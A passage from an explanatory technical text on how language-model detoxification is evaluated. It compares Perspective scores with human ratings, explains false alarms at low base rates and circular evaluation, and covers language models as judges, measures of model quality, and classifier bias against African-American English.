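For each version, the researchers chose 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. These were up to 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, so raters had more text to judge than a 20-token fragment. The 49 raters were contractors with about an hour's training. At least three of them labelled each continuation "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and averaged the rest, counting both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

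Detoxified models rarely produce text with a high Perspective score, so a random sample would have contained almost none. The researchers therefore over-sampled high-scoring text. They sorted texts into four bands by the score of the prompt and continuation together, then drew 35% of the sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15% from each of the two above. When they calculated a model's average, they weighted the ratings to correct for the over-sampling. If 1% of a model's output falls in the top band but 15% of the rated texts do, each rating from that band gets a fifteenth of the weight it would otherwise have.

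They also limited high-scoring texts to 30% to protect the raters. Even so, 62% of the raters reported at some point that the work was worse for their well-being than similar tasks without toxic language.

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 across all the models. Welbl and colleagues call this level of agreement fair and comparable to that in earlier studies. Three raters therefore give only a rough judgement of a single text, and no classifier could match such judgements perfectly. Averages over hundreds of texts are more reliable.

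Those averages mostly support the automatic metrics. The interventions lowered human toxicity ratings, and models with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings too. In the unmodified model's output, people were also more likely to call a text toxic if it had a higher score. The smaller human studies of GeDi, DExperts and activation steering had similar results. A large drop in the toxicity score is therefore good evidence that a model's output has become less abusive.

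### High scores on harmless text

Automatic scores and human ratings disagree on the few texts that still score high after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues compared the two for continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75. People found far fewer of these texts toxic than you would expect from the scores, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the high-scoring texts were harmless.

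Some of the mistakes are hard to explain. These all come from a model with both a training filter and an output filter:

- A description of an India pale ale, "a refreshing brew with a hint of spiciness", scored 0.90.
- An advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95.
- A review of music software called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81.

The product's name probably explains the last score, but nothing in the other two texts would make anyone leave a discussion. The false positives also often contain words for social groups, such as "gay".

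The researchers also calculated how closely Perspective's ranking of texts matched the raters' ranking within each band of scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Prompts | Score below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Toxic | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Strictest training filter | Toxic | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
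| Unmodified | Non-toxic | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Strictest training filter | Non-toxic | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

For texts that followed toxic prompts, the correlation in the top band fell from 0.65 to 0.13, but this drop is based on very few texts. The sampling plan drew about 45 of each model's 300 texts from the top band, and only some of those followed toxic prompts. With all three remedies combined, only three texts remained in that band.

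For the non-toxic prompts, the correlation in the top band was already slightly negative before any detoxification, so filtering can't be the only reason Perspective ranks high-scoring texts badly. The finding that most high scores were false alarms doesn't depend on these correlations, and is the more useful result.

### Rare toxic text and false alarms

In the earlier forum example, most of the comments that scored 0.7 were false alarms because toxic comments were rare. The same happens to a model's output as detoxification succeeds. Let *p* be the share of texts that are toxic, *s* the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless texts that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged text is toxic is

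$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. Here is what happens with 100,000 texts from a model before and after a very successful intervention:

| | Before: 5% toxic | After: 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 950 | 999 |
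| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 83% | 8% |

In this example the score understates the improvement, since the number of toxic texts fell by 98% but the number of flagged texts fell by only 80%. Eliminating the last 100 toxic texts would remove only 90 more flags, while making the model avoid whatever sets off the false alarms could remove up to 999. From this point on, the developer can lower the score more by suppressing harmless text than by suppressing abuse. Welbl and colleagues likewise worried that further reductions in their own models' scores might only worsen the side effects, without making the text any less toxic to human readers.

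The 1% false-alarm rate is only an illustration, and it is too high for the most heavily filtered model. If each harmless continuation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 0.22 over 25 continuations. The filtered model's figure after non-toxic prompts was 0.01. But even with a lower false-alarm rate, most flags are wrong if toxic text is so rare that flagged harmless texts outnumber flagged toxic ones.

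### What filtering leaves behind

The calculation above assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same. Filtering can change them, because the toxic texts that remain are the ones the filter missed.

Suppose an output filter catches 90% of the 5,000 toxic texts, leaving 500. If the classifier that grades the result also catches 90% of toxic texts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it will flag 450 of those 500. But if the two classifiers were trained on similar comments, the remaining texts are probably hard for both, and the grader might flag only 250. The number of toxic texts has then fallen by a factor of 10, but the number the grader flags has fallen by a factor of 18, from 4,500 to 250. This selection effect makes a remedy look better than it is, while false alarms on a large amount of harmless text make it look worse.

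The human study is much better at finding false alarms than missed abuse. About 105 of each model's 300 texts came from the lowest band of scores. Even if people had found none of these toxic, the true rate in that band could still have been almost 3%. At that rate, a model that writes millions of texts would produce a lot of abuse that the metrics don't count.

One way to look for selection is to compare Perspective with BERT, the classifier behind the output filter. If selection were the main problem, each classifier should agree less with people after it has done the filtering itself. These are the rank correlations with human ratings over the whole range of scores:

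| Remedies | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter (uses Perspective) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter (uses BERT) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The training filter fits the prediction, since Perspective's correlation falls much more than BERT's. The output filter doesn't fit it, because BERT did the filtering, yet its correlation rose slightly and Perspective's fell. Adding PPLM to both filters brings both correlations back to where they started, which no simple account would predict. Some of these differences are probably noise, given that there were 300 texts per model, chosen partly by their Perspective scores. Selection is a plausible explanation, but these figures don't show how much it matters.

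### Circular evaluation

Hartmann and colleagues argue that relying on Perspective made the field's evaluations circular. Researchers used the same tool to filter training data, label benchmarks and score the finished models. A model can then get a better score by avoiding harmless text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic, and this can't be detected from the scores alone.

RealToxicityPrompts, one of Hartmann and colleagues' examples, is a clear case of circularity because its creators used Perspective at every step, from selecting the sentences to scoring the continuations. DExperts is a weaker example. Hartmann and colleagues include it among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores, but its developers sorted their training comments by human annotators' votes. They also don't measure how much circularity distorts the results, and they say this part of their case rests on qualitative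 evidence and their survey of the literature.

Welbl and colleagues deliberately filtered outputs with a different classifier from Perspective, which they used for scoring. Perspective scores still fell sharply, so the improvement wasn't just the result of filtering and scoring with the same classifier. But the two classifiers are less independent than they look. The filter, BERT, learned from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that Jigsaw had crowdworkers label for toxicity. PPLM's classifier learned from another set of comments, which Jigsaw had released for a public competition. All three classifiers, including Perspective, learned from Jigsaw's labels, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

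People rated the detoxified text as less toxic without any classifier's help, so the improvement can't come entirely from the circularity of using classifiers both to detoxify text and to score it. That circularity could still exaggerate the improvement or hide the loss of harmless text.

Even the human study isn't fully independent of Perspective, because the raters worked from a slightly adapted version of its annotation instructions. Their ratings can show whether the classifier applies its definition of toxicity correctly, but not whether the definition is a good one.

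Moving from Perspective to Detoxify doesn't remove the problem, since Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Recent work relies heavily on Detoxify. *UniDetox* (2025) and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) both use it instead of Perspective to compute the two standard metrics over 25 continuations, and Wang and colleagues used it for their steering experiments. *UniDetox* also gives Perspective results in an appendix, which is worth doing, but agreement between two classifiers both trained on Jigsaw's data is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

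### Language models as judges

A newer option is to give a language model a definition of toxicity and ask it whether a text fits, which doesn't require a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels. Whether the answers match human judgement depends a lot on the model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts about AI. Three researchers had labelled the posts using Perspective's definition of toxicity, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged 112 (15%) toxic. Every model received the same definition and the same rules for borderline cases. The table shows four of the eight models. The share of posts flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

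| Judge | Toxic posts it flagged | Flagged posts that were toxic | Share of all posts flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 73% | 16% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 61% | 21% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 50% | 29% | 0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38% | 73% | 8% | 0.45 |

The best model judged toxicity about as well as a person. On posts from communities devoted to arguing about AI, agreement between pairs of human annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 before they discussed their answers. But the measured toxicity can depend heavily on which model is the judge. Given identical instructions, GLM-4-32B would label 8% of the same posts toxic, and GPT-5-mini would label 29%.

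The base-rate problem also affects these judges. GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 33 of the 654 harmless posts, or 5%. If it made errors at the same rates on a detoxified model's output, and 0.1% of that output were toxic, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because heated Reddit arguments are probably harder to judge than beer reviews, but a developer would have to check.

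Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested GPT-5-mini as a judge of hate speech, rather than toxicity, in text generated by language models. It matched the human label for 86% of about 7,800 texts. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its error rate also varied with the model that wrote the text, from 6% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for OPT, an older open model from Meta. A judge like this could make one model look more hateful than another simply because it mislabels that model's text more often.

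In the same study, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5, of which 72% was hateful, but only 0.61 on text from GPT-4, of which 30% was hateful. The lower share of hateful text explains only part of this drop. If Perspective had made errors at the same rates on both models' text, its F1 on GPT-4's text could not have been lower than about 0.70, so GPT-4's text must also have been harder to classify. The researchers obtained many of the texts with prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards, so the 72% and 30% figures don't measure how often the models produce hateful text in ordinary use.

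Using language models as judges can also make evaluation circular again. When Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's labels as the correct answers for a new set of texts, OpenAI's moderation service scored best on every measure. On the original texts, with human labels, a different classifier had the highest F1. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's service benefited from being graded by an OpenAI model. The two sets of texts differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but it is a good reason not to use a company's models to grade that company's classifier.

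Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, toxicity scores from GPT-4.1-nano correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and scores from a small Gemma model at 0.72. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared judges on text in nine languages that systems had rewritten to be less toxic. A specialised classifier beat all the language models only in Chinese and tracked human ratings poorly in the other languages. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdict when someone paraphrased or translated a response without changing its meaning. The judges did better on explicit harms such as violence than on subtler ones.

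Under some conditions, a language model may be a better guide to public opinion than a few human raters. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group being studied, and asked language models what percentage of that group would find each comment toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

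This is less surprising than it sounds, because individual opinions vary so much. Suppose 30% of a group would call a comment toxic. One person's answer is either 0 or 1, so its average squared error as an estimate of 0.30 is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Averaging five people's answers reduces the error to 0.042. A model that always outputs "50%" has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04, which is slightly better than five people. Running the model again doesn't reduce its error, but averaging 50 people's answers brings theirs down to about 0.004. By this reasoning, a good language model might have matched the three raters per text in the DeepMind study, but it couldn't replace a large panel.

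Amin and colleagues also found situations in which models did worse. On a second dataset, which contained ratings of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the group became smaller or more narrowly defined. People were also better than most of the models at predicting how the views of non-binary people would differ from those of men on particular comments. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a rule about what counts as toxic instead of estimating what people would think.

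## What happens to language-model quality

The strictest training filter made the DeepMind model clearly worse at predicting text, yet the people who read its output found it about as grammatical and sensible as before. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Papers on detoxification use the word "quality" for at least five:

| Measure | How researchers get it | What it can miss |
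|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | They check what probability the model gives to human writing that it did not train on | Faults in the model's own writing, such as repetition |
| Accuracy on tasks | They count correct answers to test questions | Skills outside the test, and lower confidence that doesn't change the answer |
| Human ratings of samples | People judge generated texts one at a time | Subjects the model no longer writes about |
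| Perplexity of generated text | Some language model scores the output | Repetitive or bland text, which scores well |
| Ability to recognise toxicity | They train a classifier on the model's activations, or train the model itself to detect abuse | How well the model writes |

Perplexity of generated text is the easiest of these to misread, because it shares its name and formula with perplexity on human writing. Suppose a 100-token text gets stuck after 20 tokens and repeats one phrase to the end. If the scoring model gives the first 20 tokens an average loss of 2.4, which is normal for web text, and gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the average loss is

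$$\frac{20 \times 2.4 + 80 \times 0.05}{100} = 0.52.$$

That is a perplexity of about 1.7, compared with about 11 for ordinary web text, so the broken text gets a much better score.

Perplexity can also be high for good text. Wang and colleagues scored their steered text with the unsteered model. If that model would have continued a prompt with an insult, it gives a polite continuation a low probability, which raises perplexity even if the continuation is well written.

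Perplexity and judged fluency disagreed in some cases. On prompts based on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic language, the older way of choosing attention heads raised LLaMA's perplexity from 13.0 to 19.4, but the fluency rating GPT-4o-mini gave its output barely changed, from 1.50 to 1.49. For Mistral, the old and new choices of heads gave almost the same perplexity, 10.9 and 10.8, but fluency ratings of 1.04 and 1.49. The ratings varied by 0.1 to 0.4 between the two halves of the data, so the exact gaps in fluency are uncertain.

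### Loss on more and less toxic text

Welbl and colleagues measured loss on about 365,000 C4 documents kept out of training, grouped by Perspective score. They also tested the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last row shows results for a smaller model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Model | All of C4 | Score below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 or more | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
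| Unmodified, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Trained without scores above 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 2.49 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Trained without scores above 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Trained without scores above 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Unmodified, 417 million parameters | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the unmodified model's loss on C4 as 2.40. The comparisons here use the 2.37 in the table.)

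With the strictest filter, loss on the most toxic documents rose by 0.90, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. Most of that increase was intended, since the filter is meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text. But loss also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which raises perplexity by about 19%. Over the whole of C4, loss rose by 0.29, which raises perplexity by 34%.

The large rise on toxic text adds very little to that average because so little of the text is toxic. The shares in the next table are estimates based on the number of documents each training filter removed, assuming the test documents have a similar mix.

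| Perspective score | Share of documents | Rise in loss, strictest filter | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 42% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Toxic documents make up about 2% of the total. Even if they were two and a half times as long as average, as Longpre and colleagues found for high-scoring documents in their version of C4, they would contribute less than 0.015. Almost all of the damage is therefore to text that Perspective doesn't score as toxic, and more than half is to the middle band, which probably includes a lot of civil writing about subjects that attract abuse. The contributions add up to 0.26 rather than the published 0.29, perhaps because the average is over tokens and documents in the middle band are longer.

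The losses also suggest that a filter mainly hurts the model on the kind of text it removes. The 0.1 filter deleted 43% of the corpus but kept every document scoring below 0.1, and loss on those documents rose by only 0.02. The 0.05 filter also deleted about 63% of the documents scoring below 0.1, and loss on documents in that range rose by 0.17. Having less data may explain part of this larger rise, since only 78 million documents were left, but the researchers saw no sign of overfitting.

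The loosest filter seems to offer a much better trade-off than the strictest. It raised loss on toxic text by 0.54, which is 60% of the strictest filter's 0.90, but it raised overall loss by only 0.05, about a sixth of the strictest filter's 0.29.

Welbl and colleagues point out that the most heavily filtered model has roughly the same overall loss as the 417-million-parameter model, which is less than a third of its size. But the two models have different weaknesses. The filtered model has a lower loss on the least toxic documents (2.47 against 2.55) and on Wikipedia (3.14 against 3.19). It has a higher loss on the middle toxicity band (2.80 against 2.68) and a much higher loss on toxic text. Using a smaller model raises loss on every kind of text, while strict filtering raises it most on the kind of text it removes.

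### Predicting the last word

LAMBADA tests how well a model can predict the final word of a passage. The right word usually depends on something much earlier in the passage, such as which character is speaking, so the test measures how well a model keeps track of a longer text.

The unmodified model got 50.1% of the words right. Accuracy fell to 48.5% with the loosest filter, 43.9% with the middle one and 34.9% with the strictest. The small 417-million-parameter model got 41.9%, seven points more than the model with the strictest filter, although the two had nearly the same overall loss.

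Average loss can hide a large drop in the probability of a single important word. Suppose a 100-token passage ends with the answer to a question. If the probability of that last word falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the loss per token rises by ln 3 / 100, or about 0.01. That increase is easy to miss in a table of losses, but the model may now pick a different word and get the question wrong.

This doesn't explain why the filtered model did worse than the small one. One possible reason is that the passages come from novels. Longpre and colleagues found that the books in their corpus contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources, so a filter that removes everything scoring above 0.05 may remove a great deal of fiction, or web text that resembles it. No one has tested this explanation on these models.

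The fall is also much larger than the question-answering losses in Longpre and colleagues' study, which were under 3%. Their models had extra training on question answering before the test, while the DeepMind models predicted LAMBADA's words without extra training for the task.

### Recognising toxic text

Filtering also made the DeepMind model somewhat worse at recognising toxic text, as it did with Longpre and colleagues' models. Welbl and colleagues trained PPLM's linear classifier on the activations of different versions of the DeepMind model. Its F1 score was 0.78 with the unmodified model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one.

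If the classifier makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms, an F1 score of 0.78 means that for every 100 toxic comments, it catches 78, misses 22, and wrongly flags 22 harmless ones. At 0.73, there are 27 of each error, an increase of nearly a quarter. The researchers call the drop modest, and most of the information about toxicity evidently remains in the activations. However, a classifier this simple can only use what the activations represent clearly, so a more powerful one might find more.

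The drop matters most for self-debiasing and PPLM, which both rely on what the model has learned about toxicity. When the researchers tuned PPLM, they chose a step size of 25 for the filtered model and 15 for the unmodified one. A weaker classifier might need bigger steps to have an effect, but other differences between the models could also explain the change.

Later training can improve a model's ability to recognise toxic text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), instruction-tuned models were consistently better than their base versions at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones. But later training might not restore that ability in a heavily filtered model, since extra training on labelled examples didn't in Longpre and colleagues' experiments.

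### What the raters saw

The 49 raters in the DeepMind study also judged whether each continuation was comprehensible, grammatical, and consistent with the prompt in style and topic. They could answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no". These are the average scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Remedies | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
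| Output filter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Both filters | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The largest difference from the unmodified model is a four-point improvement for PPLM, whose continuations stayed closer to the prompt. With 300 texts per model, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

PPLM sometimes gets stuck in repetition, and the researchers removed its most repetitive texts before the raters saw them. For each text, they calculated the shares of words, word pairs and word triples that were distinct, and discarded the text if the three shares averaged below 0.5. The ratings therefore describe only the remaining PPLM texts and don't show how often the method fails.

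For the filtered models, loss and ratings disagree mainly because they evaluate different text. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, including text about subjects that are now rare in its training data. Raters judge the model's own continuations of a prompt, which can avoid those subjects.

In one example from the paper, the prompt begins a sentence about what will become of "the 99%", a slogan for everyone except the very rich. The unmodified model wrote that they would be the losers. The filtered model wrote that they would be able to get the Apple Watch as well, then went on about Apple's developer conference and phone software. The filtered model's text is readable and fairly grammatical, and its toxicity score is 0.08, compared with 0.71 for the unmodified model's text. A rater might mark it down a little for consistency, but a single text can't show whether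 the model has stopped writing about inequality, because any writer might go off on a tangent once.

Nucleus sampling also helps to hide the damage, because errors in the probabilities of the tokens it discards don't show up in the generated text. Those errors can still raise the loss, which is measured on every word in human-written text, including the unusual ones.

The questions may also have been too easy. The unmodified model already scored 0.98 on two of the three, and the texts were at most 100 tokens long. Ratings for the 417-million-parameter model would have helped, but the published ratings don't include it. If that model had also scored 0.98, it would be clear that the questions couldn't detect a loss of quality of this size.

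So the ratings are good evidence that filtering doesn't make a model write garbled sentences. They say little about how much the model knows.

### How little output filtering can raise the loss

A model can stop writing about some subjects without this showing in its ratings or its loss. Welbl and colleagues proved this for loss under output filtering.

With a simple output filter, the model writes a text *x* with probability $p(x)$. If the classifier approves the text, the program returns it. If not, the program returns it with a small probability ε, and otherwise discards it and starts again. The small probability keeps the program from running forever when the classifier approves nothing.

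Let $c(x)$ be the chance that the program accepts *x*, which is either 1 or ε, and let *Z* be the average chance that it accepts an attempt:

$$Z = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

The program returns *x* on the first attempt with probability $p(x)c(x)$. It gets to a second attempt with probability $1-Z$, to a third with probability $(1-Z)^2$, and so on. Adding these up gives the probability that it eventually returns *x*:

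$$p_c(x) = p(x)\,c(x)\,\big[1 + (1-Z) + (1-Z)^2 + \cdots\big] = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

*Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller, and $c(x)$ is at least ε. It follows that

$$p_c(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x).$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens *n* turns this into a statement about loss per token:

$$L_{\text{filtered}} \le L_{\text{original}} + \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

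The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the limit holds however biased it is. The filter makes a rejected text much less likely as a whole, and the loss per token spreads that single penalty over every token. With ε = 10⁻⁸, −ln ε is about 18.4, so the loss per token can rise by at most 0.18 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.018 for one of 1,000. Changing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes the filter 10,000 times stricter but only doubles the limit.

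Suppose that a tenth of a model's texts are about women and that the classifier rejects all of them. With ε = 10⁻⁸, only about one returned text in 900 million would be about women, but the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by only 0.18. If a tenth of the test texts were about women, the average loss would rise by less than 0.02, whereas the strictest training filter raised the average loss by 0.29. Anyone who compared the two filters on average loss would conclude that this one did less damage, even though it removed almost all texts about women from the output.

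The gaps that Welbl and colleagues calculated for their own classifier are small too. On Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of several ethnic backgrounds, a filter with ε = 10⁻⁸ that rejected scores above 0.05 raised the loss by at most 0.05 for any group. With a cutoff of 0.01, the upper limits were 0.21 to 0.30. The penalty per token is larger because these sentences are short.

The proof doesn't cover a filter that generates four texts and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. Such a filter would return the highest-scoring possible text only if the model generated it all four times, so that text's probability would be $p(x)^4$ and its loss would quadruple. In practice, the loss on the same Wikipedia sentences rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. The filter in the toxicity tests is weaker because it stops early if it finds an acceptable text, so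 it should have a smaller effect.

Welbl and colleagues argue that the warning extends to training-set filtering. They consider a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Its output matches that data, so filtering the output and training a second model on the texts that pass amounts to filtering the original training data. If the second model also learns perfectly, it will have the same blind spots as the output filter and the same small rise in loss.

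The strictest training-set filter made the model worse at predicting a document's words even given all the preceding text, as well as less likely to start certain texts. Loss rose by 0.17 per token, which adds up to 68 over a 400-token document, far more than the 18.4 that even a near-total ban on such documents could add. Because loss rises sharply with this kind of damage but barely changes under a ban, a large rise is evidence of harm, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

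### Quality measures in 2026

On DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues called for an "ensemble of metrics" rather than a single one. Recent papers usually report several. Many combine perplexity on Wikipedia text with accuracy on MMLU, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did when they set limits on how much steering could reduce quality. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses both and adds the perplexity of the generated text, as scored by the open model Mistral-7B.

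Measuring perplexity on the prompt as well as the continuation can understate how much steering harms language-model quality. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) measures it on both together in its toxicity experiments. Steering can't change the prompt's text, so if the prompt's tokens count towards the average, they dilute the effect. With a 12-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, a rise of 1 in the continuation's average loss becomes a rise of about 0.63 overall, and perplexity goes up by 87% instead of 172%.

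Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, made MMLU more sensitive by recording the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. If the probability on one question drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and the correct option is still the most likely, accuracy stays the same but the average falls.

Their method steers only those components of the activation that currently look toxic. Combined with an existing steering method, it had these effects:

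| Model | Toxic continuations | Probability of correct MMLU option | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, not steered | 6.5% | 0.586 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B, steered | 2.1% | 0.569 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, not steered | 6.4% | 0.539 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, steered | 2.1% | 0.546 | 14.0 |

On Gemma, MMLU got slightly worse and perplexity slightly better, while on Qwen it was the other way round. The changes are small, but anyone using only one of these measures would conclude that quality improved on one model and declined on the other.

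Perplexity on human text can also miss repetition, so Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, measured it separately. They calculated the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in the model's output. Entropy is high when a text contains many different sequences and falls to zero when it repeats a single one. They also compared the words in each generated text with those in a Wikipedia article on the same subject, and called the similarity "consistency". Their own method, GLOSS, removes directions associated with toxic words from the model's weights. Here are some of their results:

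| Model and method | Toxicity score | WikiText perplexity | Variety (entropy) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 0.469 | 9.67 | 5.59 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on safe examples | 0.416 | 9.53 | 5.20 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3-14B, GLOSS | 0.214 | 10.14 | 5.42 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-2 9B, unmodified | 0.424 | 15.76 | 5.40 | 0.364 |
| Gemma-2 9B, preference training | 0.291 | 15.16 | 5.21 | 0.341 |
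| Gemma-2 9B, GLOSS | 0.228 | 17.37 | 4.94 | 0.358 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on safe examples and training Gemma on preferences both improved perplexity slightly, but the output became more repetitive and less like the reference articles. Duan and colleagues conclude that GLOSS preserves general capabilities well. On Qwen, though, its consistency score fell by 22% while perplexity rose by only 5%, so that conclusion depends on which measure is used. The other measures are also imperfect, because a string of random words would have very high entropy, and a text can use the same words as a Wikipedia article and get every fact wrong.

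Papers also use the word "fluency" for different measures, so two papers can both report that fluency did not decline without having measured the same thing. Duan and colleagues use it for entropy, Wang and colleagues for a rating by GPT-4o-mini, and Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, for perplexity on WikiText.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, also had two judges compare how well steered and unsteered models followed instructions. They tested several methods of choosing which tokens to steer, comparing them at equal shares of steered tokens. When the aim was to reduce toxicity, only their own two methods led both judges to prefer the steered model's output at every share tested. Judges' preferences are closer than perplexity to what users care about. But a judge may prefer an answer partly because it is more polite,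 and the comparison would then count the drop in toxicity again as a gain in quality.

The popular Wikipedia test is less informative for selective methods. Fereidouni and colleagues designed theirs to leave harmless text almost unchanged, and the method that Singh and colleagues propose changes an activation only along directions linked to toxicity. Such methods should have little effect on encyclopaedia articles, so stable perplexity there is roughly what one would expect from their design. A harder test would use civil writing about crime, religion or sex, which a classifier is more likely to flag by mistake. In the DeepMind study, documents with toxicity scores between 0.1 and 0.5 accounted for more than half of the damage, and a test set of Wikipedia articles probably contains few such documents.

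## Text about and by marginalised groups

Detoxification can damage a language model's topic coverage and its dialect coverage. Topic coverage is how well the model predicts and writes text about a group, such as an encyclopaedia article on a gay politician. Dialect coverage is how well it handles text in a group's own variety of language. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of poor topic coverage in Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A model that answers questions about Black history well but writes nonsense after a tweet in African-American English has poor dialect coverage.

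African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans. Detoxification studies usually compare it with White-Aligned English (WAE). Several identify the dialect using a statistical model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. In those studies, an "AAE tweet" is one whose wording the model associates with African Americans, whatever the author's race.

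### How classifiers become biased

A lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, so the words for these groups appear in a larger share of toxic comments than of harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the harmless ones. The word then appears in 50 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones, so about 36% of the comments containing it are toxic, compared with 10% overall. A classifier trained on these comments could learn to raise its toxicity score whenever the word appears, even if every label were correct.

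Labels for text in dialect are often wrong because many crowdworkers don't know African American English (AAE) and mistake friendly or neutral remarks for offensive ones. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets.

Perspective API shows a similar pattern. Welbl and colleagues found an average toxicity score of 0.36 for AAE tweets and 0.26 for WAE tweets, and 27.9% of AAE tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so part of the gap in scores could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

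Labelled tweets give better evidence. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets. It flagged 16.8% of the AAE tweets that annotators had called harmless. Its overall accuracy was 94%, which implies that it flagged at most about 9% of all harmless tweets. The true error rate for AAE is probably higher, because the annotators probably mislabelled some harmless AAE tweets as toxic, and flags on those count as correct.

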